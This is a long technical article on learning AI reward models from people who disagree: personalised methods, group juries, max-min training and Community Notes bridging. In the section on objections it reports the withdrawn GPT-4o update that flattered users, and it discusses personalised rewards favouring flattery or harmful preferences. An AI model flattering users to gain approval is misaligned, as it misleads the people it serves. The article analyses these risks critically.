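A single reward model trained on equal numbers of labels from the two users gives the answers equal scores. A distributional reward model could show the developer that people disagree, but it couldn't predict which user wants which answer.

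To serve a third user, the developer has to estimate that person's weights, and a few answers may not be enough to do so. A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) would choose the short answer about eight times in ten. Someone with no preference would split ten choices at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time.

Comparisons are more informative when the answers differ more. If the short answer scored (4, 0) and the long one (0, 4), the same user would choose the short answer 92% of the time, or about nine times in ten. Random choices would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to one only 2% of the time.

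After each answer, PReF calculates which weights are still plausible and picks the pair of responses for which those weights give predictions that differ most from its current estimate. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues found that choosing informative questions halved the number a user had to answer.

### Results with simulated users

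Most of the evidence comes from simulated users, because few datasets contain many comparisons from each of many people. Poddar and colleagues created users for VPL from UltraFeedback, in which an AI scores responses on four qualities. In one version, one simulated user always prefers the more helpful response and another the more honest one. A second version has four users, one for each quality. The researchers also built a small dataset about pets, in which two users agree on the best and worst of four animals and disagree about the other two. At test time, VPL was given two to eight of a user's answers on UltraFeedback and one to four on the pets data.

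| Data | Single reward model | Distributional reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, contested pairs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

These results are for reward models built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. With Llama 2 7B and two users, VPL reached 76.4% and the single model 47.2%.

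The gains on UltraFeedback look large partly because the researchers removed every pair on which all the users agreed. When two users always disagree and supply equal numbers of labels, a single model can't exceed 50% accuracy, because any ranking it gives is right for one user and wrong for the other. If the two users disagreed on only a fifth of pairs and the models did equally well on the rest, VPL's lead of 25 points would shrink to 5.

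PAL also does well when the simulated groups are distinct. In one test, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to generated images and gave each group of users a favourite colour. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices in one setting, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. In another test, simulated people with an interest such as art or mathematics said whether they agreed with various statements. Accuracy approached 100% once PAL had as many prototypes as kinds of people, but several of these tests used 1,000 answers from each person. With too few answers per person, adding prototypes could make predictions worse.

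The advantage can disappear when users have more in common. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) compares several methods on PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users. These are the results in its most diverse setting:

| Method | Users seen in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley-Terry model | 90.3% | 90.5% |
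| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| The paper's own method | 95.6% | 95.1% |

A single model for all users predicts 90% of choices here, so even these "very diverse" users must agree on most pairs. VPL, PAL and LoRe all did worse than that model, apparently because errors in estimating each user's taste outweighed the gains from adapting to it. PReF fitted the users it was trained on but did poorly on new users, for whom a personalised system would have the least data.

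Simulated users also make the task easier because they usually follow one fixed rule. By contrast, the PRISM user who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would give an encoder contradictory evidence. Poddar and colleagues describe accurate answers from each user as a key assumption of their method.

When a language model plays the users, it may also imitate some people better than others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose collecting a limited number of human labels from the people whose preferences the AI labels represent worst, or who matter most to the application. In their training tests, which also used synthetic personas, replacing 20% of the AI labels with true ones closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone.

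### Results with real users

The results for real people are much less impressive. Chen and colleagues trained PAL on OpenAI's summarisation data, which records who made each comparison. With a single prototype, which gives everyone the same ideal point, PAL correctly predicted 59.3% of choices by annotators in the training set. It predicted 59.7% with five prototypes and 59.5% with ten. For new annotators, PAL used an average of the known users' weights instead of adapting to each person, and the figures were 59.2%, 59.5% and 59.2%.

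Chen and colleagues attribute PAL's small gain to the data. They argue that when annotators follow a strict rubric and the developer monitors their performance, the labels reflect the rubric's criteria instead of people's own preferences. That fits the way Stiennon and colleagues trained and selected their annotators, and the view that the score reflects the preferences of whoever wrote the instructions. But PAL would show the same small gain if the annotators disagreed mostly by accident, or if the model, which has only 594,000 trainable parameters, was too simple to pick up their differences.

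PReF has the most encouraging result. Shenfeld and colleagues adapted GPT-4o's responses to real users, using about ten answers from each, and those users preferred the adapted response to the default one 67% of the time. Real users' judgements of the finished responses are better evidence than a simulation. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because choosing responses with any decent reward model might improve them for everybody. Researchers could isolate it by showing users responses adapted to somebody else and checking whether the advantage over the default disappears.

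Tests like this are rare because the same people must first reveal their preferences and then judge new responses. Bose and colleagues note that researchers who work from an existing dataset can't go back to its users. These researchers usually use a language model as the judge instead, but its judgments may reflect the pooled preferences that personalisation is meant to correct.

Evidence from other studies of personalisation is mixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) cites 2025 work by Rezk and colleagues in which methods without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones, both in predicting preferences and in the quality of the final responses.

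### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) is a test that tries to separate personal fit from general quality. It contains 2,830 questions on arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of what that user needs from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covers the list and one that avoids it. In one example, the list includes communication with the user's supervisor. The better response encourages a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the other gives narrow technical advice.

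Five annotators rated how well the responses met the user's needs on a scale from 1 to 5. The first kind scored about 4.9 and the second about 1.5. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the first kind the higher score.

| Reward model | Information about the user | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Profile and list of needs | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
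| Bradley-Terry, Llama 3B | Profile withheld | 69.0% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| VPL, Llama 8B | Profile | 62.7% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| PAL, Llama 8B | Profile | 52.0% | 56.7% | 57.3% |

The best score without the list, 75.9%, came from a model with no information about the user. Ma and colleagues explain that personal needs overlap with general ideas of a good answer, such as clear structure and practical advice. The score therefore measures how often a general judgement also suits the individual. Giving ordinary reward models the user's history made them worse, but results improved when a separate model first used the history to predict what the user would need.

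VPL and PAL performed worse than a plain Bradley-Terry model, but the benchmark put them at a disadvantage. Both methods were designed to learn from several comparisons by the same person, and the benchmark has only one question per user. The researchers had to rebuild both to work from a written profile, and trained them on data from other users.

The benchmark doesn't completely separate personal fit from quality. Annotators rated the helpfulness of the worse-fitting responses between 4.3 and 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the better-fitting ones. A simple classifier that counts function words, such as "the" and "of", picked out the better-fitting response 61% to 65% of the time after training on the benchmark's own pairs. Ma and colleagues treat this limited accuracy as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but many of the reward models they tested scored only slightly above 65%.

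A good score may also be a poor guide to the quality of the responses a reward model leads to in use. The researchers used each of six reward models to choose among 16 responses from a small language model, and then to train the language model. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both tests. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for choosing and 0.37 for training, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

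### What it takes to recover individual preferences

A developer can learn shared reward functions only if people weigh them differently. Suppose every user gave brevity and detail equal weights of 0.5. Their choices would depend only on the sum of the two scores, so a model could overrate a response's brevity by one point, underrate its detail by one point and still predict every choice correctly. The mistake wouldn't affect these users, but the model would score the response 0.6 points too high for a new user with weights of 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for detail.

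Kang turns this idea into a condition. Let g be the error in the shared functions' scores for a response. The strength of the evidence against that error in users' choices depends on:

average of (wᵢ · g)² over all users i

This average is zero if every user is at (0.5, 0.5) and the error is (1, −1). For the two users from the earlier example it is 0.36, because each user's score would be off by 0.6 in one direction or the other. The user-diversity condition requires the average, taken over users, prompts and responses, to stay above zero for every error that would change which response is best for at least one user.

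Kang measures success by regret, the total amount by which the responses a user receives fall short of the best ones available. If the condition holds, regret eventually stops growing under a simple method that always acts on its current estimates. Otherwise, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions for every method in a broad class.

The theorem assumes that the weighted-sum formula is correct and that, for each prompt, every user prefers one response over all the others by some minimum margin. Real users may often have no such favourite, as the Malaysian annotators who accepted several responses to a prompt suggest.

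Screening candidates for agreement with the researchers, as Ouyang and colleagues did, makes pooled labels more consistent. But the more alike the annotators' weights are, the less a developer can learn from their choices about anyone outside the group. A developer who wants to personalise later would need to hire some of the people this screening rejects.

### Learning from anonymous labels

VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF all require data that shows which labels came from the same person. Many datasets don't record this, and privacy may be one reason. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that works without it.

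Their method, P3L, represents each behaviour as a point φ in a space that a network has learned without using any preference labels. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected point from the chosen one. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, then turns these differences into a list of possible preferences. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite, since one person may want more of what another wants less of. A new user answers some comparisons, and direction dⱼ gets the weight:

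kⱼ = exp(average of log σ(dⱼ · (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)))) / (the same quantity summed over all directions)

Directions that predict the user's answers well get more weight.

The anonymous labels seem to contribute little. Reversing a label only flips the sign of a difference, which affects the directions PCA finds only by shifting the average difference. When opposing preferences balance, that average is near zero whatever the labels are. P3L therefore learns mainly how behaviours differ, then infers a new user's preferences from that user's own answers. It doesn't need to estimate how many people hold each preference, which may be why it can avoid the problem Halpern and colleagues describe, in which single comparisons from unidentified people can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

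Kalra and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving and robot tasks, with simulated users who each care about one objective. The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choices.

| Task | Single reward model | VPL | P3L with identities | P3L without identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 70.2% | 66.7% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Reaching one of four targets | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
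| Moving a humanoid robot | 76.3% | 74.9% | 88.3% | 77.9% |
| Kitchen with four possible jobs | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% |

VPL did no better than the single model even though it had the annotators' identities. The researchers attribute this partly to posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs nearly the same z for every annotator and the reward model learns to ignore it.

Good predictions didn't always lead to good behaviour. In the kitchen with four possible jobs, a robot trained on the anonymous version's rewards did the job its user wanted only 5% of the time, compared with 66% for the version with identities. VPL reached 10%, although it predicted choices little better than chance. None of these tests involved language, so they leave open whether anonymous labels would be enough to personalise a chatbot.

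### Objections to personalisation

Most of these experiments count a prediction as correct if it matches the user's choice, so predicting that a user who prefers flattery will choose the flattering response counts as correct. If one of the shared functions happens to give higher scores to responses that agree with the user's opinions, a few choices are enough to raise its weight, and the data don't show whether those opinions were mistaken.

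There is some evidence that training on users' feedback can encourage flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people. The company later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The episode shows what can happen when a developer optimises for approval, though that signal was pooled across users. Personalisation could worsen the problem for people who like flattery and reduce it for those who don't.

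Another objection is that a personalised assistant will keep people in their existing views. A user who picks a few conservative or progressive answers in the first session may see mostly similar ones from then on, and any further choices among them will seem to confirm the original estimate of the user's preferences. *PREF* (2025), which presents a way to evaluate personalised text, lists filter bubbles among the risks of personalisation but doesn't measure them. Doing so would require following people over time to see whether their opinions narrow. The accuracy scores above don't measure this effect, because they compare predictions with choices users have already made.

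*PREF* also warns that personalisation can leak sensitive traits. The VPL experiments suggest how, although they use simulated users. Poddar and colleagues plotted the hidden variable z for their two kinds of user and found that a few answers from each user were enough to separate the two kinds into clusters. This was a success for their purpose, but if the two kinds had differed in religion or politics, anyone with access to z could have told which kind a user was. Anonymous training data would protect the annotators but not the eventual user, whose weights the system still has to estimate.

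Personalisation also doesn't limit harmful preferences by itself. Someone who consistently chooses abusive or dangerous responses is likely to get a reward model that scores them highly. LoRe offers slight protection because it doesn't allow negative weights. If one shared function scored harmlessness, a user could ignore it but couldn't reverse it, unless another function happened to reward harm. PReF allows negative weights. As Freedman notes, the learned functions aren't inherently interpretable, so a developer may not know whether any of them represents safety.

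Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues address this last objection in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), which proposes three layers of control. The law sets restrictions that nobody can change, the company that provides the model adds its own, and users adjust what remains. A developer could apply the idea to a reward model by choosing, for user i:

the response y with the highest rᵢ(x, y), among those with s(x, y) ≥ c

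Here, s is a safety score that is the same for everyone, and c is the lowest score the developer accepts. The rule would stop a user's preference for dangerous advice, however strong, from overriding the limit. It would do less to prevent flattery or the narrowing of a user's views, because a flattering reply can pass any ordinary safety test.

Within the limits on personalization, the developer no longer has to decide whether the short or the long answer is better. But the developer still has to choose one set of limits for everyone, and people disagree about safety too, as the annotators in *Safe RLHF* did.

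## Experiments with reward models for groups

A platform can't personalise every decision, because it must either remove a comment or leave it up, and a developer may want one safety limit for all users. People in the minority on such questions can still have influence if the developer models their judgements separately and then chooses how to combine them with other people's. Much of the early work on this used classifiers, which sort text into categories such as toxic and not toxic, but the designs carry over to reward models.

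### Predicting every annotator's label

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained models to predict how each annotator would label a post, then took the majority of those predictions, instead of taking a majority vote on the labels before training. They tested three designs, all built on BERT, on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had marked the posts as hate speech or not, with about three judging each post. F1 here measures how well each model found the posts that most of their annotators had called hateful.

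| Design | What it learns from | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | The majority label | 0.573 | 20.5 minutes |
| Ensemble | A separate model for each annotator | 0.535 | 158.4 minutes |
| Multi-label | One model, with a single final layer that outputs 18 labels | 0.569 | 22.8 minutes |
| Multi-task | One model, with a separate final layer for each annotator | 0.595 | 22.3 minutes |

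The ensemble probably did worst because each of its models was trained on only one person's labels. In the multi-task design, annotators share most of the network, so each final layer benefits from everyone's data. Davani and colleagues suggest that the multi-task model beat the ordinary classifier because majority labels can contradict each other. Two posts with the same insult may get opposite labels because different people judged them, even if each person labels consistently.

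The advantage was less clear for emotions in Reddit posts. The multi-task model beat the ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions, or four of six after the researchers dropped 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels each. The two models' score ranges largely overlapped. Modelling people separately takes a lot of data from each of them.

The separate predictions also help identify doubtful cases. On the Gab posts, the variance of the 18 predicted labels could range from 0 if they all agreed to 0.25 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.049 where the final answer matched the majority label and 0.170 where it didn't, so a platform could send high-variance posts to a human moderator.

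A final majority vote still overrules the minority. If 5 of the 18 predicted labels are "hateful", the model's answer is "not hateful". The developer can raise or lower the weight of those five labels. Davani and colleagues warn that choosing weights only to match the majority label better might exclude frequent dissenters, and so marginalise them more than ordinary majority voting does.

They also expected one layer per annotator to take too much computation for datasets with thousands of annotators, and suggested grouping people who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tests this idea and reports that models with one output per group beat both majority labels and individual annotator models, and take less computation to train than the individual models.

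### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer state whose predicted labels should count. The developer describes who should fill each of twelve seats, by characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and politics. For each comment, the system then works through these steps:

1. It draws annotators from the dataset who fit the twelve descriptions.
2. It predicts how toxic each of them would find the comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
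3. It averages the twelve predictions.
4. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same composition and takes the median. A result of 1 or more means "toxic".

Suppose the system predicts an average rating of 1.5 from women and 0.8 from men. A jury of four women and eight men averages 1.03, so the system labels the comment toxic. With three women and nine men, the average falls to 0.98 and the label changes to non-toxic. The system can search for the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on the developer's choice of jury. The developer can also vary the jury by topic, for example by adding women when a comment is about women's rights.

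The network that predicts the ratings combines a language model's representation of the comment with learned representations of the annotator and the annotator's groups. It was trained on 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 annotators. Most annotators rated only about 20 comments, so the network predicts their other ratings using what it has learned from similar people, as a film recommender does.

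| Information used | Average error in predicting one person's rating |
|---|---|
| The comment alone (ordinary classifier) | 0.90 |
| The comment and the person's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and the individual | 0.61 |

Less than a third of the improvement came from knowing people's demographic groups. The rest came from knowing the individual, which fits the evidence that people vary widely within groups. The ordinary classifier was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. Those errors fell to 0.65 and 0.62 in the full model.

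Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each compose a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the answers. Of the annotators who labelled the dataset, 74% were White. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as large in the moderators' juries as among these annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Two annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments where decisions were reversed, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

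The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of changing the jury, because the two systems also differ in accuracy. In predicting the average rating of ten actual annotators, the jury model had an error of 0.27 and the ordinary classifier had an error of 0.41. The two would therefore disagree on some comments even if the jury had the same make-up as the dataset. Running the jury model with that make-up would isolate the effect of the moderators' choices. The figure also doesn't measure whether the changed decisions were better.

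### Raising the worst-off group's score

Jury learning requires knowing which groups annotators belong to. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead infers groups from annotators' preferences. It finds several sets of preferences using expectation-maximisation, the procedure Dawid and Skene used to estimate one true answer from conflicting reports. In outline, the procedure starts with several reward models, matches each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the annotators matched to it, and repeats the matching and retraining.

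The language model is then trained to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

maximise over π: (minimum over groups u of the average of r_u(x, y)) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r_u is group u's reward model, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. *MPO* (2025) relates this objective to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, where the weights are always those least favourable to the language model.

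The case for separate reward models rests on a theorem about how far a pooled reward model must be from a group's own. Writing φ for the parameters of the pooled model and φ_u for those of group u's model, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that:

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / (4D)

η_u is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the features that describe responses. With two groups that supply 90% and 10% of the feedback, the guaranteed mismatch is nine times as large for the smaller one.

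The paper "MaxMin-RLHF" calls a related theorem, about the trained language model, an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. But no single language model can be ideal for two groups that want different things, however many reward models the developer trains. The MaxMin-RLHF method changes which group the model serves less well.

In one experiment on film reviews, the majority cared almost only about whether the text was positive, and the minority almost only about whether it was short. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive text but did not satisfy the minority's preference for brevity. Chakraborty and colleagues report that MaxMin-RLHF outperformed existing methods in tests with GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. But a short, positive review would satisfy both groups, so raising the minority's score need not lower the majority's.

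The cost appears when the groups want incompatible things. Suppose 80% of people want a secular reply to a grieving user and 20% want a religious one:

| Reply | Majority's score | Minority's score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers both kinds of comfort | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Religious | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If we ignore the penalty, the max-min rule picks the reply that offers both. The majority loses one point compared with its favourite reply and the minority gains three, which many people would consider fair. If no such reply is available, the rule gives the secular reply half the time and the religious reply the other half. Both groups then average 2 points, and the average over all people falls from 3.2 to 2. The rule would make the same choice if the minority were 1% of the population, because the formula ignores group size.

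It also assumes that scores from different reward models are comparable, although the zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary. If all the minority's scores for this prompt were 5 points higher, the majority would always have the lower score, and the rule would pick the secular reply. A developer must fix the zero point and scale of every group's scores before "worst off" has a definite meaning, and that choice can determine which group gets the reply it prefers.

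### Reweighting groups the developer already knows

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the arbitrary zero point by comparing losses instead of scores. They start from known groups and add the group's name or number to each prompt. The language model then minimises the DPO loss of the group whose choices it predicts worst:

minimise over π: maximum over groups g of L_DPO(π, data from g)

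Training does this gradually. After each example, the algorithm multiplies the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and updates the language model using the new weights. If two groups start with equal weight and their losses are 0.9 and 0.5, one round of updates with a step size of 1 changes the weights to about 60% and 40%. If the gap persists for five rounds, the first group's weight reaches 88%.

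In tests on survey answers from different countries, Ramesh and colleagues report that their method improved results for the worst-served groups and narrowed the gaps between groups compared with ordinary training. They acknowledge that optimizing for the worst-served group may be too cautious and reduce average performance, and they explore a compromise between that group's performance and the average.

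The model receives the group as an input and can answer each group differently, so in principle no group has to give anything up. Trade-offs still arise because the groups share one network and some supply less data. MaxMin-RLHF, by contrast, trains a model to answer every group in the same way.

However, a group can have a high loss even when the model isn't neglecting it. If members of a group split 60 to 40 on every pair, no model can reduce that group's loss below 0.67, whereas the minimum for a group that splits 90 to 10 is 0.33. The algorithm may keep adding weight to the divided group even after the model has learned all it can about it. The same would happen with a group of careless annotators.

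### A jury that changes over time

Adaptive pluralistic alignment, which Freedman proposed in May 2026, addresses a different risk. A system that represents people fairly today may hold later generations to values they no longer share. The method has three stages:

1. **Personal reward models.** The developer fits shared reward functions and a few weights for each person, as LoRe does.
2. **Democratic filtering.** A language model writes several varied responses. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one that the user sees.
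3. **Updating the jury.** Later, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer fits only their weights and adds these people to the pool of jurors.

Updating the jury takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the language model or the shared functions. Freedman also suggests that a varied jury may be harder to exploit than one pooled reward model, since a response that takes advantage of a flaw in one juror's model still needs votes from the others.

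The proof of concept used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman set by hand how strongly the people of each period value care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Three-quarters of the 16th-century group, for instance, were "traditionalists" who put most weight on authority and purity. The fitted reward models ranked between 86% and 91% of response pairs the way the simulated people would have.

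Juries of 30 then chose among responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules. Plurality picks the response with the most first places, and instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the one with the fewest. The others were Borda and Copeland. Juries from a single century chose the same response under all four rules in seven of nine cases. A jury drawn equally from the three centuries did so on only one question:

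| Question | Mixed jury's choice under plurality or instant runoff | Under Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | The 16th-century jury's favourite | The 20th-century jury's favourite |
| Marriage | The 16th-century jury's favourite | The 20th-century jury's favourite |
| Witchcraft | The favourite of both earlier juries | The same response |

The 21st-century jury's favourites never won, although that century supplied a third of the jurors, so equal seats didn't give the groups equal influence. One likely reason is that the 16th-century jurors agreed more with one another, which concentrated their first-place votes, while the Borda and Copeland methods favoured the 20th century's middle position. The winner also depended on which jurors were drawn. Under instant-runoff voting on marriage, the mixed jury's most frequent winner came first in only 41% of 200 random draws.

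Freedman also considers a jury made up of people recruited in the last ω rounds, and proves a limit on how far its values can be from the current population's:

distance ≤ error in fitting the jurors + error from sampling them + (ω − 1)δ / 2

δ is the most that the population's values can change between rounds. With five rounds of jurors, outdated views add at most 2δ. A shorter window reduces that error but leaves fewer jurors, so sampling error grows.

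The limit applies only to the jury's values, so a small change in the membership of a divided jury can still change the winner. It also measures values only as far as the original reward functions can express them. In the experiment, those functions were the six moral concerns Freedman had used to build the simulated people, so by design they could express those people's values in every century. Functions learned from real annotators in one period might be unable to represent a concern that becomes important later.

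### Choosing whose preferences to collect

All these methods depend on having labels from the people they are supposed to represent. To decide whose human labels to collect, Ding and colleagues give each person i a utility U_i, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the human and AI labels that stand in for that person's preferences. Their method then chooses which comparisons to ask about so as to maximise total welfare:

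J = sum over people of wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

The weight wᵢ reflects how much a person matters to the application, and the constant ε is 0.5 in the experiments. The exponent ρ determines how much extra concern goes to people the labels represent badly. At ρ = 1, equal improvements count equally. At ρ = −5, a small improvement for someone at 0.77 counts about 58% more than the same one for someone at 0.87. If ρ is negative enough, the best allocation is the max-min one, and the weights no longer affect it.

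The researchers simulated the choice for synthetic personas, with enough budget for a fifth of the comparisons and a randomly chosen tenth of the personas as the priority group. These are the results for the North American personas, as percentages of the maximum utility:

| How the budget is spent | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.81 | 77.57 | 81.72 |
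| Equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.22 | 87.81 | 90.45 |
| Priority group counts double, ρ = −5 | 90.02 | 87.24 | 94.17 |

The priority group gained nearly four points, while the average fell slightly. The worst-represented tenth also lost slightly, even though the negative ρ was meant to protect them, but they would have lost more without it. When the priority group counted double and ρ was 1, the group took more than a third of the budget.

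These priorities about whose preferences to collect clearly changed the dataset, but they had much less effect on which personas the trained language models served best. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the settings, none of the three measures for personas in the training data differed by more than 0.13 points between settings.

The method can also miss people whose preferences every AI model mispredicts in the same way. It estimates errors by comparing one model's predictions with those of three others. If all four give a 90% chance that someone will prefer response A, the estimated squared error is 0.09. If the true chance is 10%, the actual error is 0.73, but the low estimate gives little reason to ask that person.

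In a small human evaluation, 13 annotators ranked responses by how well they suited a persona. Responses from the model trained with this method had an average rank of 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random label selection and 2.31 for a model trained on all the true labels. The annotators judged from descriptions of other people, so the test can't show whether those people would feel represented.

### Whether a group model represents its members

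Labelling a jury seat "conservative woman" can suggest that conservative women think alike. Gordon and colleagues call this the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's views from a group's. They address it by modelling individuals, drawing different members of the group for each jury, and showing the developer how much the members differ.

That protects against stereotyping when a person studies the results, but less so when the system runs automatically. Taking the median over 100 juries smooths out most of the differences between members, so the verdict is close to a weighted average of the groups' typical ratings. A woman who disagrees with most women then has little more influence than if the developer had modelled women as a single voter. Gordon and colleagues concede that any system that must produce a single decision carries this risk.

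Clusters found by an algorithm avoid demographic stereotypes and don't require annotators to disclose sensitive details. They can also fit preferences more closely, since two people of different ages and nationalities may want the same kind of answer. But the people in a cluster may not know they belong to it, and nobody can speak on their behalf. Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method partly by differences in race, age and gender, but the procedure doesn't ensure that the clusters match those differences. A racial minority whose members disagree with one another could be scattered across several clusters and lose the protection the method was supposed to give it.

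The number of clusters is also a political choice, though it looks like a technical one. A small group with unusual preferences may be merged into a larger one if there are only two clusters, but with ten it may get its own reward model and, under the max-min rule, as much protection as a group that contains half the population.

### Vetoes and the choice of weights

That protection can amount to a veto. A group can force the language model towards one response, whatever everyone else wants, by giving every other response a very low score. Groups with harmful preferences would benefit as much as mistreated minorities, unless the developer excludes some responses in advance.

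Defenders of the max-min rule can fairly reply that a group has priority only while it is the worst off, and that averaging gives small groups almost no protection. Ramesh and colleagues' compromise and the exponent ρ allow a developer to take a position between the max-min rule and averaging, but someone still has to choose that position.

Gordon and colleagues argue that someone always makes that choice. An ordinary classifier also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label the data, but its composition is usually invisible. They want organisations to publish their juries and let outsiders test other compositions, so that people can object to who was included, much as lawyers in a US court can challenge the removal of a juror.

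Publishing a jury's makeup lets people criticise the choice but doesn't make it legitimate. All 18 moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study were under 35, and on average more than ten of the twelve members of the juries they composed belonged to at least one group outside the majority. Older moderators, or the users of a particular platform, might have chosen differently. Gordon and colleagues also worry that a platform could blame the jury for an unpopular decision, and insist that the organisation remains responsible. Freedman warns that the process could look democratic but produce unrepresentative results if developers choose the jury, the questions and the voting rule without public input.

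## Field evidence from systems that reward agreement between opposed groups

In jury learning and max-min training, the developer decides whose judgements get extra weight. Other systems learn from past ratings which people usually disagree, and give the most weight to approval that comes from both sides. Researchers call this bridging. The best-known example is Community Notes, in which users of X (formerly Twitter) add corrections and context to other people's posts.

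Volunteers, called contributors, write the notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears under the post for everyone only if its score is high enough. The scheme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. TikTok, YouTube and Meta have since taken up similar schemes. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful.

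### How Community Notes scores a note

The algorithm that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe predicts how contributor u will rate note n, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general level of ratings across the platform.
- iᵤ is the contributor's leniency.
- iₙ is the note's quality, or how helpful people find it beyond what the other parts explain.
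- fᵤ × fₙ is the match between the contributor's viewpoint and the note's. It is positive if both numbers have the same sign.

The platform decides whether to show a note based only on iₙ. In the 2022 version, a note with a score of at least 0.40 appeared publicly, one at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and anything in between needed more ratings. Contributors don't state their politics. The algorithm infers their viewpoints from their ratings, and in practice the inferred viewpoints closely follow the left-right divide.

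Suppose 80 annotators have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally lenient, and μ is 0. All of the 80 and none of the 20 approve of note X, while 70% of each group approve of note Y. For note X, quality plus viewpoint must equal 1 to match the larger group's ratings, and quality minus viewpoint must equal 0 to match the smaller group's, so the note's quality and viewpoint are both 0.50. For note Y, the sum and the difference are both 0.70, so its quality is 0.70 and its viewpoint is 0.

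| Note | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Raw approval | Viewpoint (fₙ) | Quality (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Z | 0% | 100% | 20% | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Note X has higher raw approval than note Y (80% to 70%), but note Y has the higher adjusted score (0.70 to 0.50). The adjusted score does not depend on the size of each side.

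This calculation leaves out regularisation, a penalty on large values that the real system needs. Without it, viewpoints of +0.4 and −1.6 would fit the ratings just as well. Zero would then be the average annotator's viewpoint instead of the midpoint between the sides, and note X would have the highest score, 0.80. Wojcik and colleagues penalise μ, leniency and quality five times as heavily as the viewpoint numbers. The model therefore uses viewpoint to explain the ratings as far as it can, and a note needs approval from people with varied viewpoints to get a high quality score. The penalty also pulls scores towards zero, so the 0.40 threshold doesn't apply to the numbers in the table.

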